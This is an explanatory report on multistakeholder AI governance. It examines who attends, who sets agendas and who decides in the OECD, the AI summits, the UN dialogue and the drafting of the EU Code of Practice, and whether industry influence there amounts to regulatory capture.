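# Multistakeholder AI governance: legitimacy and corporate influence

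## What is multistakeholder AI governance, and how would we know if it had been captured?

AI governance is the laws, standards, principles and promises that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Governments work on it with companies, researchers and campaign groups at international summits, in bodies of the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), in drafting groups that the European Union (EU) convenes, and in committees that write technical standards. This approach is usually called multistakeholder governance, meaning that companies, civil society and experts make rules or set norms alongside governments. Civil society here means organisations that are neither state nor business, such as rights groups, trade unions and charities, and many forums also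 include universities and think tanks. Under multilateral governance, states make the rules alone, usually through a treaty body or the UN, and at most consult everyone else.

In practice, the distinction between multilateral and multistakeholder governance is blurry. While the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, was preparing its binding AI treaty, outside groups could send written comments and attend plenary sessions, but only states negotiated the text, according to Global Partners Digital's *Opening Multilateralism* (2025). That is still multilateral governance, though with some outside participation.

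Many governments and the companies defend the multistakeholder approach on the ground that nobody can govern AI without the people who build it. Critics such as the AI Now Institute and Access Now, two campaigning research and rights organisations, reply that these forums give companies influence and give everyone else attendance. Much of the disagreement depends on what "taking part" means, and it helps to separate three degrees of it:

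- **Attending:** a participant sits in the room, speaks and sends comments.
- **Setting the agenda:** a participant helps decide which problems and which remedies people discuss at all, before anyone drafts a rule.
- **Deciding:** a participant has a vote or, where a forum works by consensus, the power to block.

A company without a vote can still have a lot of influence if it supplied the first draft. The main AI forums differ widely in what they can decide.

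| Forum | What it can decide |
|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments sign declarations and companies sign voluntary commitments. Neither binds in law. |
| OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | Member states agree on principles, reports and a work programme by consensus. The principles do not bind in law. |
| UN bodies | Member states pass resolutions and can negotiate treaties. The UN's dialogue on AI is a place for discussion. |
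| EU drafting groups | Independent chairs write a code after hearing companies and others. EU authorities assess it, and companies choose whether to sign. |
| Standards committees | Members, often national standards bodies, approve technical standards. Use is voluntary unless a law gives them weight. |

### The internet as the model

The idea of governing a technology this way comes from the internet, whose technical core developed largely outside intergovernmental bodies. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit, has overseen domain names and internet addresses since its founding in 1998. Whether states should take over such functions became a major dispute at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005.

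Governments settled on a compromise in the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), the founding text of multistakeholder governance. They defined internet governance as the development and application of shared principles, norms, rules and procedures by governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles". The next paragraph of the text ranks those roles. It reserves authority over public policy to governments as a "sovereign right", gives business a role in technical and economic matters, and describes civil society's role as important "especially at community level".

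The summit also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an open meeting under the UN. Its mandate lets it discuss policy, exchange information and, "where appropriate", make recommendations, but governments gave it no oversight function and made it non-binding. ICANN's policies, by contrast, directly affect who gets online, on what terms, and who earns money from it. Anyone who cites "the internet model" in favour of an AI forum should say which of the two bodies they mean.

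Research on both bodies suggests that open participation does not ensure equal influence. For *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, Jongen and Scholte (2022) interviewed 467 ICANN board members, staff and stakeholder representatives. ICANN has worked hard at inclusion, with programmes for under-represented regions, languages and young people. Yet 120 of the 467 were white men over 40 from the Global North (the richer countries) with advanced English, while only five were younger women of colour from the Global South without advanced English. When asked how far influence favoured particular groups, 48% of respondents chose the top of the scale for strong English speakers and 40% did so for the Global North. The survey may understate the inequality because it could not reach people who couldn't afford to attend or had left in frustration.

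The time and money needed to attend explain part of this. In the Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021), the policy researcher Nanjira Sambuli argues that technology governance has around 600 non-binding initiatives, and that working out which ones deserve attention can be a full-time job. Small firms, local charities and poorer countries seldom have anyone to do it. Sambuli adds that participants are unlikely to oppose a company robustly when it has paid for them to come. Sambuli also reports that the IGF is widely seen as a talking shop, and warns that when a forum cannot enforce anything, powerful players make the real decisions elsewhere. The essay offers an experienced observer's judgement rather than measurements, but its account of the IGF is consistent with the mandate that governments wrote in Tunis.

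Counting seats by sector also records people's affiliations at only one moment, and people move. Tjahja, Meyer and Shahin (2021) tracked attendance at the IGF and found, in preliminary results, that up to 20% of returning participants had changed organisation at least once, though not all of them will have changed sector.

### Formal seats at the OECD

The OECD is a useful example because it has given outsiders formal places and published the terms of their participation. Its committee on digital policy recognises four stakeholder groups: Business at OECD, the Trade Union Advisory Committee, a civil society council and a technical community committee. All four take part in the OECD's working party on AI governance, whose members are mainly national officials, and nominate people to the OECD's network of AI experts.

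A first group of experts did preparatory work for the OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in May 2019. The OECD lists 55 participants. Thirty-three came from national delegations or the European Commission, four from Business at OECD, two from the civil society council, two from the unions and one from the technical community. The other 13 were listed as invited experts, but five of them worked at technology companies or company laboratories, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and two at civil society organisations. Counted by employer, industry had nine members, civil society four and the unions two. Industry's share was therefore about 16%, roughly double that of Business at OECD alone, but still far below the government share.

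The OECD (2024) set out the terms under which today's expert groups work. Each member country and each of the four stakeholder groups may nominate two experts to each expert group. Anyone beyond that number joins as an observer, with almost the same rights in practice, so the limit does not cap attendance. The groups meet online every six to eight weeks for about 90 minutes. Experts may suggest agenda items, and the chairs seek full consensus but can accept "rough" consensus, meaning that more than half agree. The groups are advisory and issue no official decisions. The OECD does not pay experts and covers their travel only in unusual cases.

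On paper, then, a union and a software company hold equal places, but the company can use its place more easily. Its policy staff can attend unpaid meetings as part of their jobs, while a small charity has to find the time. Business at OECD runs its own digital policy committee, which meets twice a month and sends members to OECD sessions at ministerial, working-party and expert level. There are no comparable figures here for the unions or the civil society council, so the size of the gap is a guess, but after ICANN it is hard to doubt that the gap favors business.

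GPAI began in 2020 as a separate partnership of 15 founding members, meant to connect governments with researchers and practitioners. Its Council was responsible for all major decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, so its experts advised and ran projects. Of the 150 experts in 2023, 56% came from science, 21% from industry, 8% from civil society, 7% from international organisations, 6% from government and 2% from trade unions, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). Industry had about two experts for every one from civil society and trade unions combined.

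The mix of members varied widely around these averages, depending on the working group's subject. In the group on innovation and commercialisation, 18 of the 33 experts came from industry and one from civil society (GPAI, 2023). In the 30-member group on responsible AI, 17% worked in the private sector and 63% in universities, according to the OECD's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2025). Business topics naturally attract business people, but commercialisation policy also affects workers and consumers, who had almost no representatives in the commercialisation group.

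In July 2024 GPAI merged into the OECD, in a partnership that the OECD (2024) announced with 44 countries. The design is in a concept note that GPAI (2024) approved the month before, and the three degrees of participation map onto it neatly:

- **Attending:** business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community sit as observers in the Plenary, the main working body, and join ministers in the Council.
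- **Setting the agenda:** the same groups have places on the Steering Group, which prepares proposals and takes no decisions, and there they may propose agenda items and projects.
- **Deciding:** only member states decide, by consensus.

Membership has since grown to 46 countries and the EU, with more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Senegal is the only African member. In its current summary of the Steering Group, the OECD lists business and civil society but not the unions. The summary may just be abbreviated, or the unions may have lost the place they had in the 2024 note.

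Among international AI forums, the OECD is close to the best case for formal inclusion, but it gives no vote to outsiders, whether companies or charities. If companies have more influence there than others do, they must get it through expertise, staff time, the agenda or their contacts with national governments.

### Deserving acceptance and being accepted

Legitimacy is the right to make rules that others have reason to accept. People judge it by who takes part, how the participants reach decisions, and what results, which political scientists often call input, throughput and output legitimacy. Jongen and Scholte use a related division in *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, sorting an institution's qualities into purpose, procedure and performance.

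An arrangement can do well on one criterion and badly on another. A closed committee of engineers may produce an excellent safety standard, and a wide public consultation may produce a text that nobody uses. GPAI has a clear, published decision procedure, but few poor countries are members and its results are not binding. How people weigh these criteria depends partly on who they already think should decide. Those who think authority should rest with governments, because governments answer to voters, will be glad that companies have no vote at the OECD, while those who distrust governments on surveillance or policing will regret that rights groups have no vote there either.

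Participation can also look generous but have little effect on decisions. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) examines the consultations that AI companies run themselves, such as citizen assemblies and public votes on how a chatbot should behave. Companies tend to ask for quick comments on narrow questions and seldom involve the public in choosing the questions. A firm can then claim to have considered all sides without changing its plans. Cohen and Suzor want people outside the process to be able to challenge a decision afterwards, which requires the ability to organise, divided power and independent information. The same demand makes sense for an international forum, where a useful question is what participants can do if the final text ignores their comments.

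All of this concerns whether an institution deserves acceptance. Whether people accept it is a separate, empirical question about what Jongen and Scholte call sociological legitimacy. Their ICANN survey shows that the two can differ widely. Most respondents saw large inequalities of influence, and many found them troubling, yet these perceptions had almost no association with confidence in ICANN, even among people in the disadvantaged groups. Perceived inequality between North and South was a partial exception. Only 32 respondents reported low or very low confidence. Insiders seemed to care more about accountability and whether ICANN solved problems.

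The sample is a reason for caution about this result, even if a defender of ICANN could take it as good news that the people who know the institution best trust it. People who keep coming to meetings are the ones most likely to believe in them. *Legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, an earlier article by the same scholars, supports this. It found that confidence was similar across sectors and regions but fell with distance from the institution's core, and that many elites had never heard of ICANN. High approval among the delegates at an AI summit would likewise be weak evidence that the summit deserves anyone else's approval.

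### A two-part test for capture

Capture is a narrower charge than illegitimacy and needs more proof. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. The outcome may be the content of a rule, its enforcement, or the design of the agency behind it.

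Both conditions are necessary, so much of what people loosely call capture doesn't qualify. A rule that companies lobbied for is not capture if it serves the public, nor is a bad rule that a government wrote through haste or ignorance, even if it happens to suit industry. The presence of companies on a committee does not by itself prove capture either. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, since regulators need to know how the technology works.

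Other writers define capture more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. On that reading, nearly all successful lobbying counts, including lobbying by charities, and the word loses its force as a criticism. The same paper also explains that capture is a real danger in AI because policymakers who know they lack expertise ask those who have it, and the dominant companies that supply it have interests of their own.

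In the oldest model of capture, set out by the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms often want regulation because strict rules such as licensing keep new competitors out. Wei and colleagues report that most commentators on AI use the term in this sense, to mean that large laboratories ask for licensing rules that start-ups cannot afford to follow. The modern literature adds the opposite case, in which firms lobby for rules that are too weak, or for none. Evidence for one kind of capture is nearly evidence against the other, so anyone who alleges capture has to specify which they mean. The allegation can also serve the accuser's interests, as when a company that opposes a safety rule says it shields a rival from competition.

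*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the leading AI firms could capture a central AI regulator, but so could established groups that AI threatens, including lawyers, the healthcare industry and media companies. Wei and colleagues left such groups out of their study.

They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, most of them in the United States, to find out how influence works in practice. None of the experts worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The researchers drew up a list of 15 mechanisms of influence and asked which ones mattered. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying and private meetings in 13, academic capture in 10, and control of information in nine. Academic capture means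 that companies shape research that policymakers later rely on. It affects how to read the GPAI figures above, because an expert whom GPAI counts under "science" may depend on a company for funding or computing power.

Most interviewees feared that rules would be too weak. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors. One of them thought firms were not yet seeking regulatory barriers because they had not successfully commercialised their products, though they have since done so. Another thought such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

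These numbers reflect expert opinion about US policy at one moment, not how much influence companies had. The sample was small and not random. The interviewers also showed people a table of mechanisms before asking which were important, and this may have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured at the time. Wei and colleagues warn against announcing that it had, and caution that capture in international institutions may take quite different forms.

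Both parts of the test are hard to apply. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to innovation and legal certainty, so any claim that a policy is "against the public interest" will need an argument about which goals count. Showing that industry influence caused the outcome is even harder. The OECD AI Principles, for example, are voluntary, which suits companies, and company staff sat in the group that prepared them. But the OECD issues non-binding recommendations on many subjects, and governments had their own reasons to prefer one. To establish capture, a critic would need to show that governments were ready to go further and that industry talked them out of it, for instance from successive drafts, records of meetings, or industry demands that reappear in the final wording.

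## Who gets into the room, and who sets the agenda?

The first international AI summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to complain about it. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Access Now and the AI Now Institute were among those who signed.

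The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" and objected to both its guest list and its agenda. In their view, it focused on speculative dangers from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) while the companies that build those models tried to shape the rules. They wanted governments to address harms people already suffered, such as being fired by an algorithm, unfair loan decisions and biometric surveillance. The two complaints need separate answers, because a summit could invite more unions and still focus on risks such as bioweapons.

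The government defended both choices. Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom Sunak had appointed to help run the summit, said the venue had room for about 100 people. The only companies admitted would be those "building the most powerful models", and Clifford said the aim was to scrutinise them, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*. The focus on frontier risk was deliberate. There were 24 earlier events for people without an invitation, most with ministers present, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of its consultations.

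Those consultations came too late to shape the agenda much, because the government had already published five objectives for the summit. Its six partners in hosting them were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, techUK (a trade association for technology companies) and the Founders Forum (a network of entrepreneurs), so no union or rights group helped to host. Participants did raise jobs, bias and disinformation. The government's summary also records a warning that complex rules could lead to regulatory capture in favour of large firms.

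A week after the summit, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Clifford and Emran Mian, the senior official in charge of digital technologies (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Mian said people had "massively oversold" the split between groups worried about present harms and groups worried about catastrophe, and pointed to the published guest list. Clifford added that one round table had opened with a demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. But he also said the summit had focused particularly on catastrophic risk, and that countries still disagreed about whether discrimination and unequal economic effects were safety issues.

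The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 46 bodies under academia and civil society, 39 under industry and related organisations, 27 governments besides the host, and seven international organisations. It includes no trade unions. Mian was right that the list mixes the two camps, since it includes both the Algorithmic Justice League and the Future of Life Institute. AI Now and Mozilla, which both signed the protest letter, are also listed. But this mix does not address the unions' complaint that they were excluded.

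The lead of 46 over 39 also depends on generous categories. Seventeen of the 46 are universities or parts of universities, with Oxford appearing three times. Another is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funding body that Clifford chaired. The list does not fit Clifford's rule for companies very well, since Sony, Salesforce and the security firm Trail of Bits were not known for building the most powerful models. Their inclusion means there was probably room for a union too.

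### The second day at Bletchley

On the second day the organisers used a separate invitation list. Clifford told MPs it had two tracks. In one, the technology secretary chaired a meeting of ministers from all 28 countries, including China, who backed a scientific report on AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the other, Sunak met like-minded governments and nine developers. Seven of the nine had already made voluntary safety promises to the White House. The organisers added Mistral, a French company that releases open models, and Elon Musk's xAI.

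This smaller group produced the summit's main agreement with companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the EU and the developers, with Google and Google DeepMind listed separately. The developers agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme national-security risks before release. Clifford told MPs that the agreement was not binding and that in theory the companies could walk away the next day. The government had not asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it wanted to test models in the form the public would use.

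Clifford said China was absent from this track because Chinese and western AI companies served separate markets and such intrusive testing relied on existing security ties. That is a reasonable explanation for China's absence, but not for why so few people from civil society took part. Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, according to the AI Now Institute's *Global Leaders Commit to Pre-Deployment AI Safety Testing*. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but called the agreement fragile until lawmakers enacted it.

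*AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* contains the AI Now Institute's main charge. In a joint statement, the institute and other summit guests argued that treating a narrow section of the industry as the primary experts on AI could concentrate power further in that industry and lead to unsuitable rules. Kak's speech suggests how this might happen. If everyone at a summit assumes that progress means ever larger models, progress requires chips, cloud computing and data that a few firms control. Officials will then discuss how to make those firms' products safe and may never ask whether the firms should have so much power.

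In the AI Now Institute's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*, Kak described a "complete industry capture of this conversation". That would be a serious case of agenda-setting, though regulatory capture also requires a policy outcome. The evidence that companies set Bletchley's agenda is mixed. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* points out that the official term "frontier AI" echoes the name of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body. But many people outside the companies also worry about catastrophic risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, even signed the joint statement asking governments to address present harms as well.

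AI Now made its charge as an invited speaker, so the organisers did include some critics. By Kak's account, though, they invited very few, and only after they had chosen the subject.

### Who counts as civil society?

Open Philanthropy, then a large grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was one of the 46 bodies listed under academia and civil society. It met the usual definition of civil society because it was neither a state nor a business. But less than three weeks before Bletchley, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy's money was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

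The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board.

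Critics told Politico that this was a conflict of interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would shift lawmakers' attention from present harms to licensing rules that only the leading companies could meet.

Those involved rejected this. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue any particular policy, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. He also said rules for frontier models would burden rich companies most and so help smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. In a 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic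 risks, but it also welcomed ideological diversity.

The sums are small compared with ordinary corporate lobbying. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that five technology giants spent nearly $69 million lobbying the US government in 2022. The comparison is loose because the companies' lobbying covered far more than AI. A fellow who helps draft a bill may also have more influence per dollar than a lobbyist who has to ask for a meeting.

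Not all the companies wanted what the network's critics said they wanted. An Anthropic co-founder publicly opposed licensing in June 2023. IBM and Meta later led a campaign against tough rules for frontier models, with Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz on the same side, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Talk of catastrophe could therefore serve a few leading laboratories, but it does not serve the industry as a whole.

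The dispute over resources has continued. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious, but argues that the movements most concerned with them receive outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. The Bletchley guest list put RAND and the Center for AI Safety in the same category as Open Philanthropy, and Politico reported that both had received Open Philanthropy grants. RAND said that its rules prevented funders from influencing its work. Even so, these links make it hard to count all three as an independent check on the companies. A guest list that also gave participants' funding would be more informative.

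### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Clifford told MPs that Britain had pitched the next two summits to their hosts, South Korea and France, as safety summits. The Seoul summit, held largely online in 2024, kept that theme and produced further company safety commitments. France changed the name to the AI Action Summit in 2025 and emphasised AI in the public interest, and India chose "impact" as the theme in 2026. Host governments have had a good deal of control over the theme. The series has no permanent secretariat, and organisations that want to influence the next summit may have little notice of who will host it.

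Companies have kept a reserved place through these changes. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second day of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits consistently went to closed talks between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society. AI Now published the essay, which was written a month before the Delhi meeting.

The Paris AI Action Summit was meant to be more open. It had a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders, and more than 1,000 people took part. Yet civil society groups struggled to get in, and governments spent the second day in closed sessions, according to DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025). Only governments contributed to the final communiqué, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. By that account, companies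 had no formal role in writing it either, and any influence they had on it must have come through governments.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first in the Global South, and India opened it to the public. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley. India also set up working groups and put accredited civil society sessions on the main programme.

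The programme gives some idea of who used this space. Gupta (2026), in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, examined 793 public events just before the summit opened. Government bodies were involved in organising about 40% of them, and companies and trade associations organised another 35%, leaving roughly a quarter for everyone else. Chief executives had a round table and leaders had a plenary, but unions and human rights groups had nothing comparable. In a rough keyword search, Gupta found that words such as "innovation" and "scale" were common across the agenda, while "human rights" and "surveillance" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries.

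Gupta directs the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group that often criticises the government. The analysis covers who organised events rather than who influenced the declaration. The state, rather than business, organised the largest share. For an Indian rights group, the government's control of the programme may be as much of a problem as the companies' presence.

The organisers of India's AI summit did not let civil society attend on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives, according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. They write from the Global Network Initiative, a human rights body whose members include technology companies, and from National Law University Delhi. They credit India with real openness, and with a declaration that more than 90 countries signed and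 that takes up the concerns of poorer countries. But they object that civil society is increasingly invited to speak while still having almost no part in setting agendas or making decisions, which they call a "participation paradox".

Dates and prices keep people out as well. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, complained that the Delhi summit clashed with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan. Gupta reports that hotel rooms reached $6,000 a night. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027, and visas and living costs there will be obstacles for many people from the Global South.

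### The United Nations

The UN's strongest claim to legitimacy is that every country belongs to it. In October 2023 the Secretary-General set up an advisory body of 39 experts from 33 countries and several sectors, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025). The members served in a personal capacity, so any who worked for a company did not formally represent it.

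*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, counted which countries had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe treaty and the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

| UN regional group | Countries party to none of the seven |
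|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The number of countries that joined all seven initiatives means little, because one of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, which only the G7's seven members could have joined. The figure of 118 is more informative, although the sample leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, in which poorer countries did take part. The count also covers only governments, so it cannot show whether anyone besides officials had a say.

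The advisers recommended a regular policy dialogue at the UN, with one part led by states and another for input from companies and civil society. The General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and people from over 1,000 other organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher totals of more than 4,200 people and over 170 countries. By either count, far more states attended than at Bletchley.

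Outsiders could also submit written suggestions before the meeting. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This nearly reverses the usual pattern, probably because a written comment costs much less than a week in Geneva.

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions praised the co-chairs and called the meeting an important start, but found that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that there were few chances to talk directly with governments. They asked for help with visas, firm confirmation of speaking slots and at least two weeks' notice of panel changes, which suggests that some people had prepared to speak without knowing whether they would.

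The coalitions also wanted the co-chairs' summary to adopt a precautionary approach and call for bans on uses such as biometric mass surveillance. The co-chairs listed four areas of emerging convergence, reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise and wider implications, the divide between countries, human rights with special attention to children, and international cooperation that includes stakeholders. None of the four mentions bans or precaution. Company lobbying might explain the omission, but so might the difficulty of finding anything that 163 governments agree on, and several of those governments use such surveillance themselves.

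### When a government's seat is not enough

Some Global South critics doubt that giving their governments more seats would solve the problem. Deshmukh and colleagues, who include Indian researchers, make an argument close to decolonial thought, which traces today's inequalities to economic relations that began under colonial rule. They say that governments claiming to speak for the Global South often advertise their populations to foreign AI companies as customers and sources of data. The same countries supply low-paid data labelling, critical minerals and, increasingly, land and water for data centres, but little is public about who captures the value.

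They do not treat the Global South as a single victim, because relations within it can be unequal too. India, for example, exports its own software platforms to poorer countries. They are also wary of openness as a remedy. India built an open digital payments system to serve the public, but Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate it.

Chinasa Okolo, a researcher who attended the Bletchley summit, told Scientific American that its main conversations left out the harm done to data labellers by their work. These workers prepare the examples from which models learn, and Okolo called them arguably the most essential workers in AI. The five coalitions argued in their read-out from Geneva that taking data without consent repeats colonial patterns, and that women and gender-diverse people bear the most harm.

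Deshmukh and colleagues offer a practical test for this critique, which is harder to check than a guest list and can sound impossible for any summit to satisfy. When a summit promises "linguistic diversity", they ask whether the money will help the dominant companies' models reach more users or pay for local alternatives that people in those countries control.

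## Do companies get the rules they want?

In 2023 some critics accused AI companies of weakening rules or keeping them voluntary. Others accused the leading laboratories of wanting strict rules to shut out smaller rivals, as in Stigler's model of capture. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the second accusation that October against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep learning team, said some large companies were stoking fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

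Both men had interests of their own, since Meta released open models and Ng's fund invests in start-ups. But they also had some evidence, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked senators in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models.

The two accusations lead to different predictions. If companies mainly weaken rules, we would expect drafts to lose obligations as lobbying continues, and the largest firms to be among those asking for cuts. If the leading laboratories want rules that keep competitors out, we would expect them to ask for licences and costly tests, and the resulting rules to burden small and open-source developers.

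### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, imposes documentation and copyright duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models must also address "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone build weapons. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this some other way.

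The Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the Code from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the process in April 2025, using interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, nearly half of the companies invited to these workshops (15) were American.

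Everyone else had less access. In the large online meetings, participants had to submit questions beforehand and could react to speakers only with emojis. They sometimes had to request a speaking slot before they had received the document under discussion. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the two groups also objected to the consultancies that helped the Commission run the process, and planned a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Wavestone, the lead firm, had received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Insiders said the contractors prepared meetings and summarised written comments. That role is modest, but a summary can affect which objections a busy chair notices.

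There is a reasonable case for separate workshops, because the Code applies to the providers and they know what is feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity through the same channels, which is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend.

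The drafts changed in the companies' favour, as Corporate Europe Observatory showed by comparing the second version with the third:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Datasets bought or taken from others | Providers carry out copyright checks | Providers make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information |
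| Copyright infringement through the model | Prohibited | Providers make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for the change on discrimination. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the assessment of several systemic risks had "suddenly become entirely voluntary". Reporters Without Borders walked out of the consultations.

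Companies did not get everything they wanted. The final Code of July 2025 still requires signatories with the most capable models to report serious incidents and, in most cases, to bring in outside evaluators, which the industry had resisted. Signatories also promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect training data from the web. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said the final draft contained important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright but that model providers had also "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Discrimination did not return to the list of risks that providers must always assess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

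### Was the Code captured?

The critics' strongest example of harm to the public interest, the first part of the capture test, is the change on discrimination. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, so lawmakers had already treated those rights as relevant. But the definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, and a biased hiring tool may run on a much simpler one. Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) argued that the draft Code went beyond the Act. If it did, cutting it back was legally sound, regardless of who asked for it.

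A similar dispute concerns energy. The Act requires providers to keep information on the energy they use to develop models, but the Code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). When the Ombudsman closed her inquiry in October 2026, she encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

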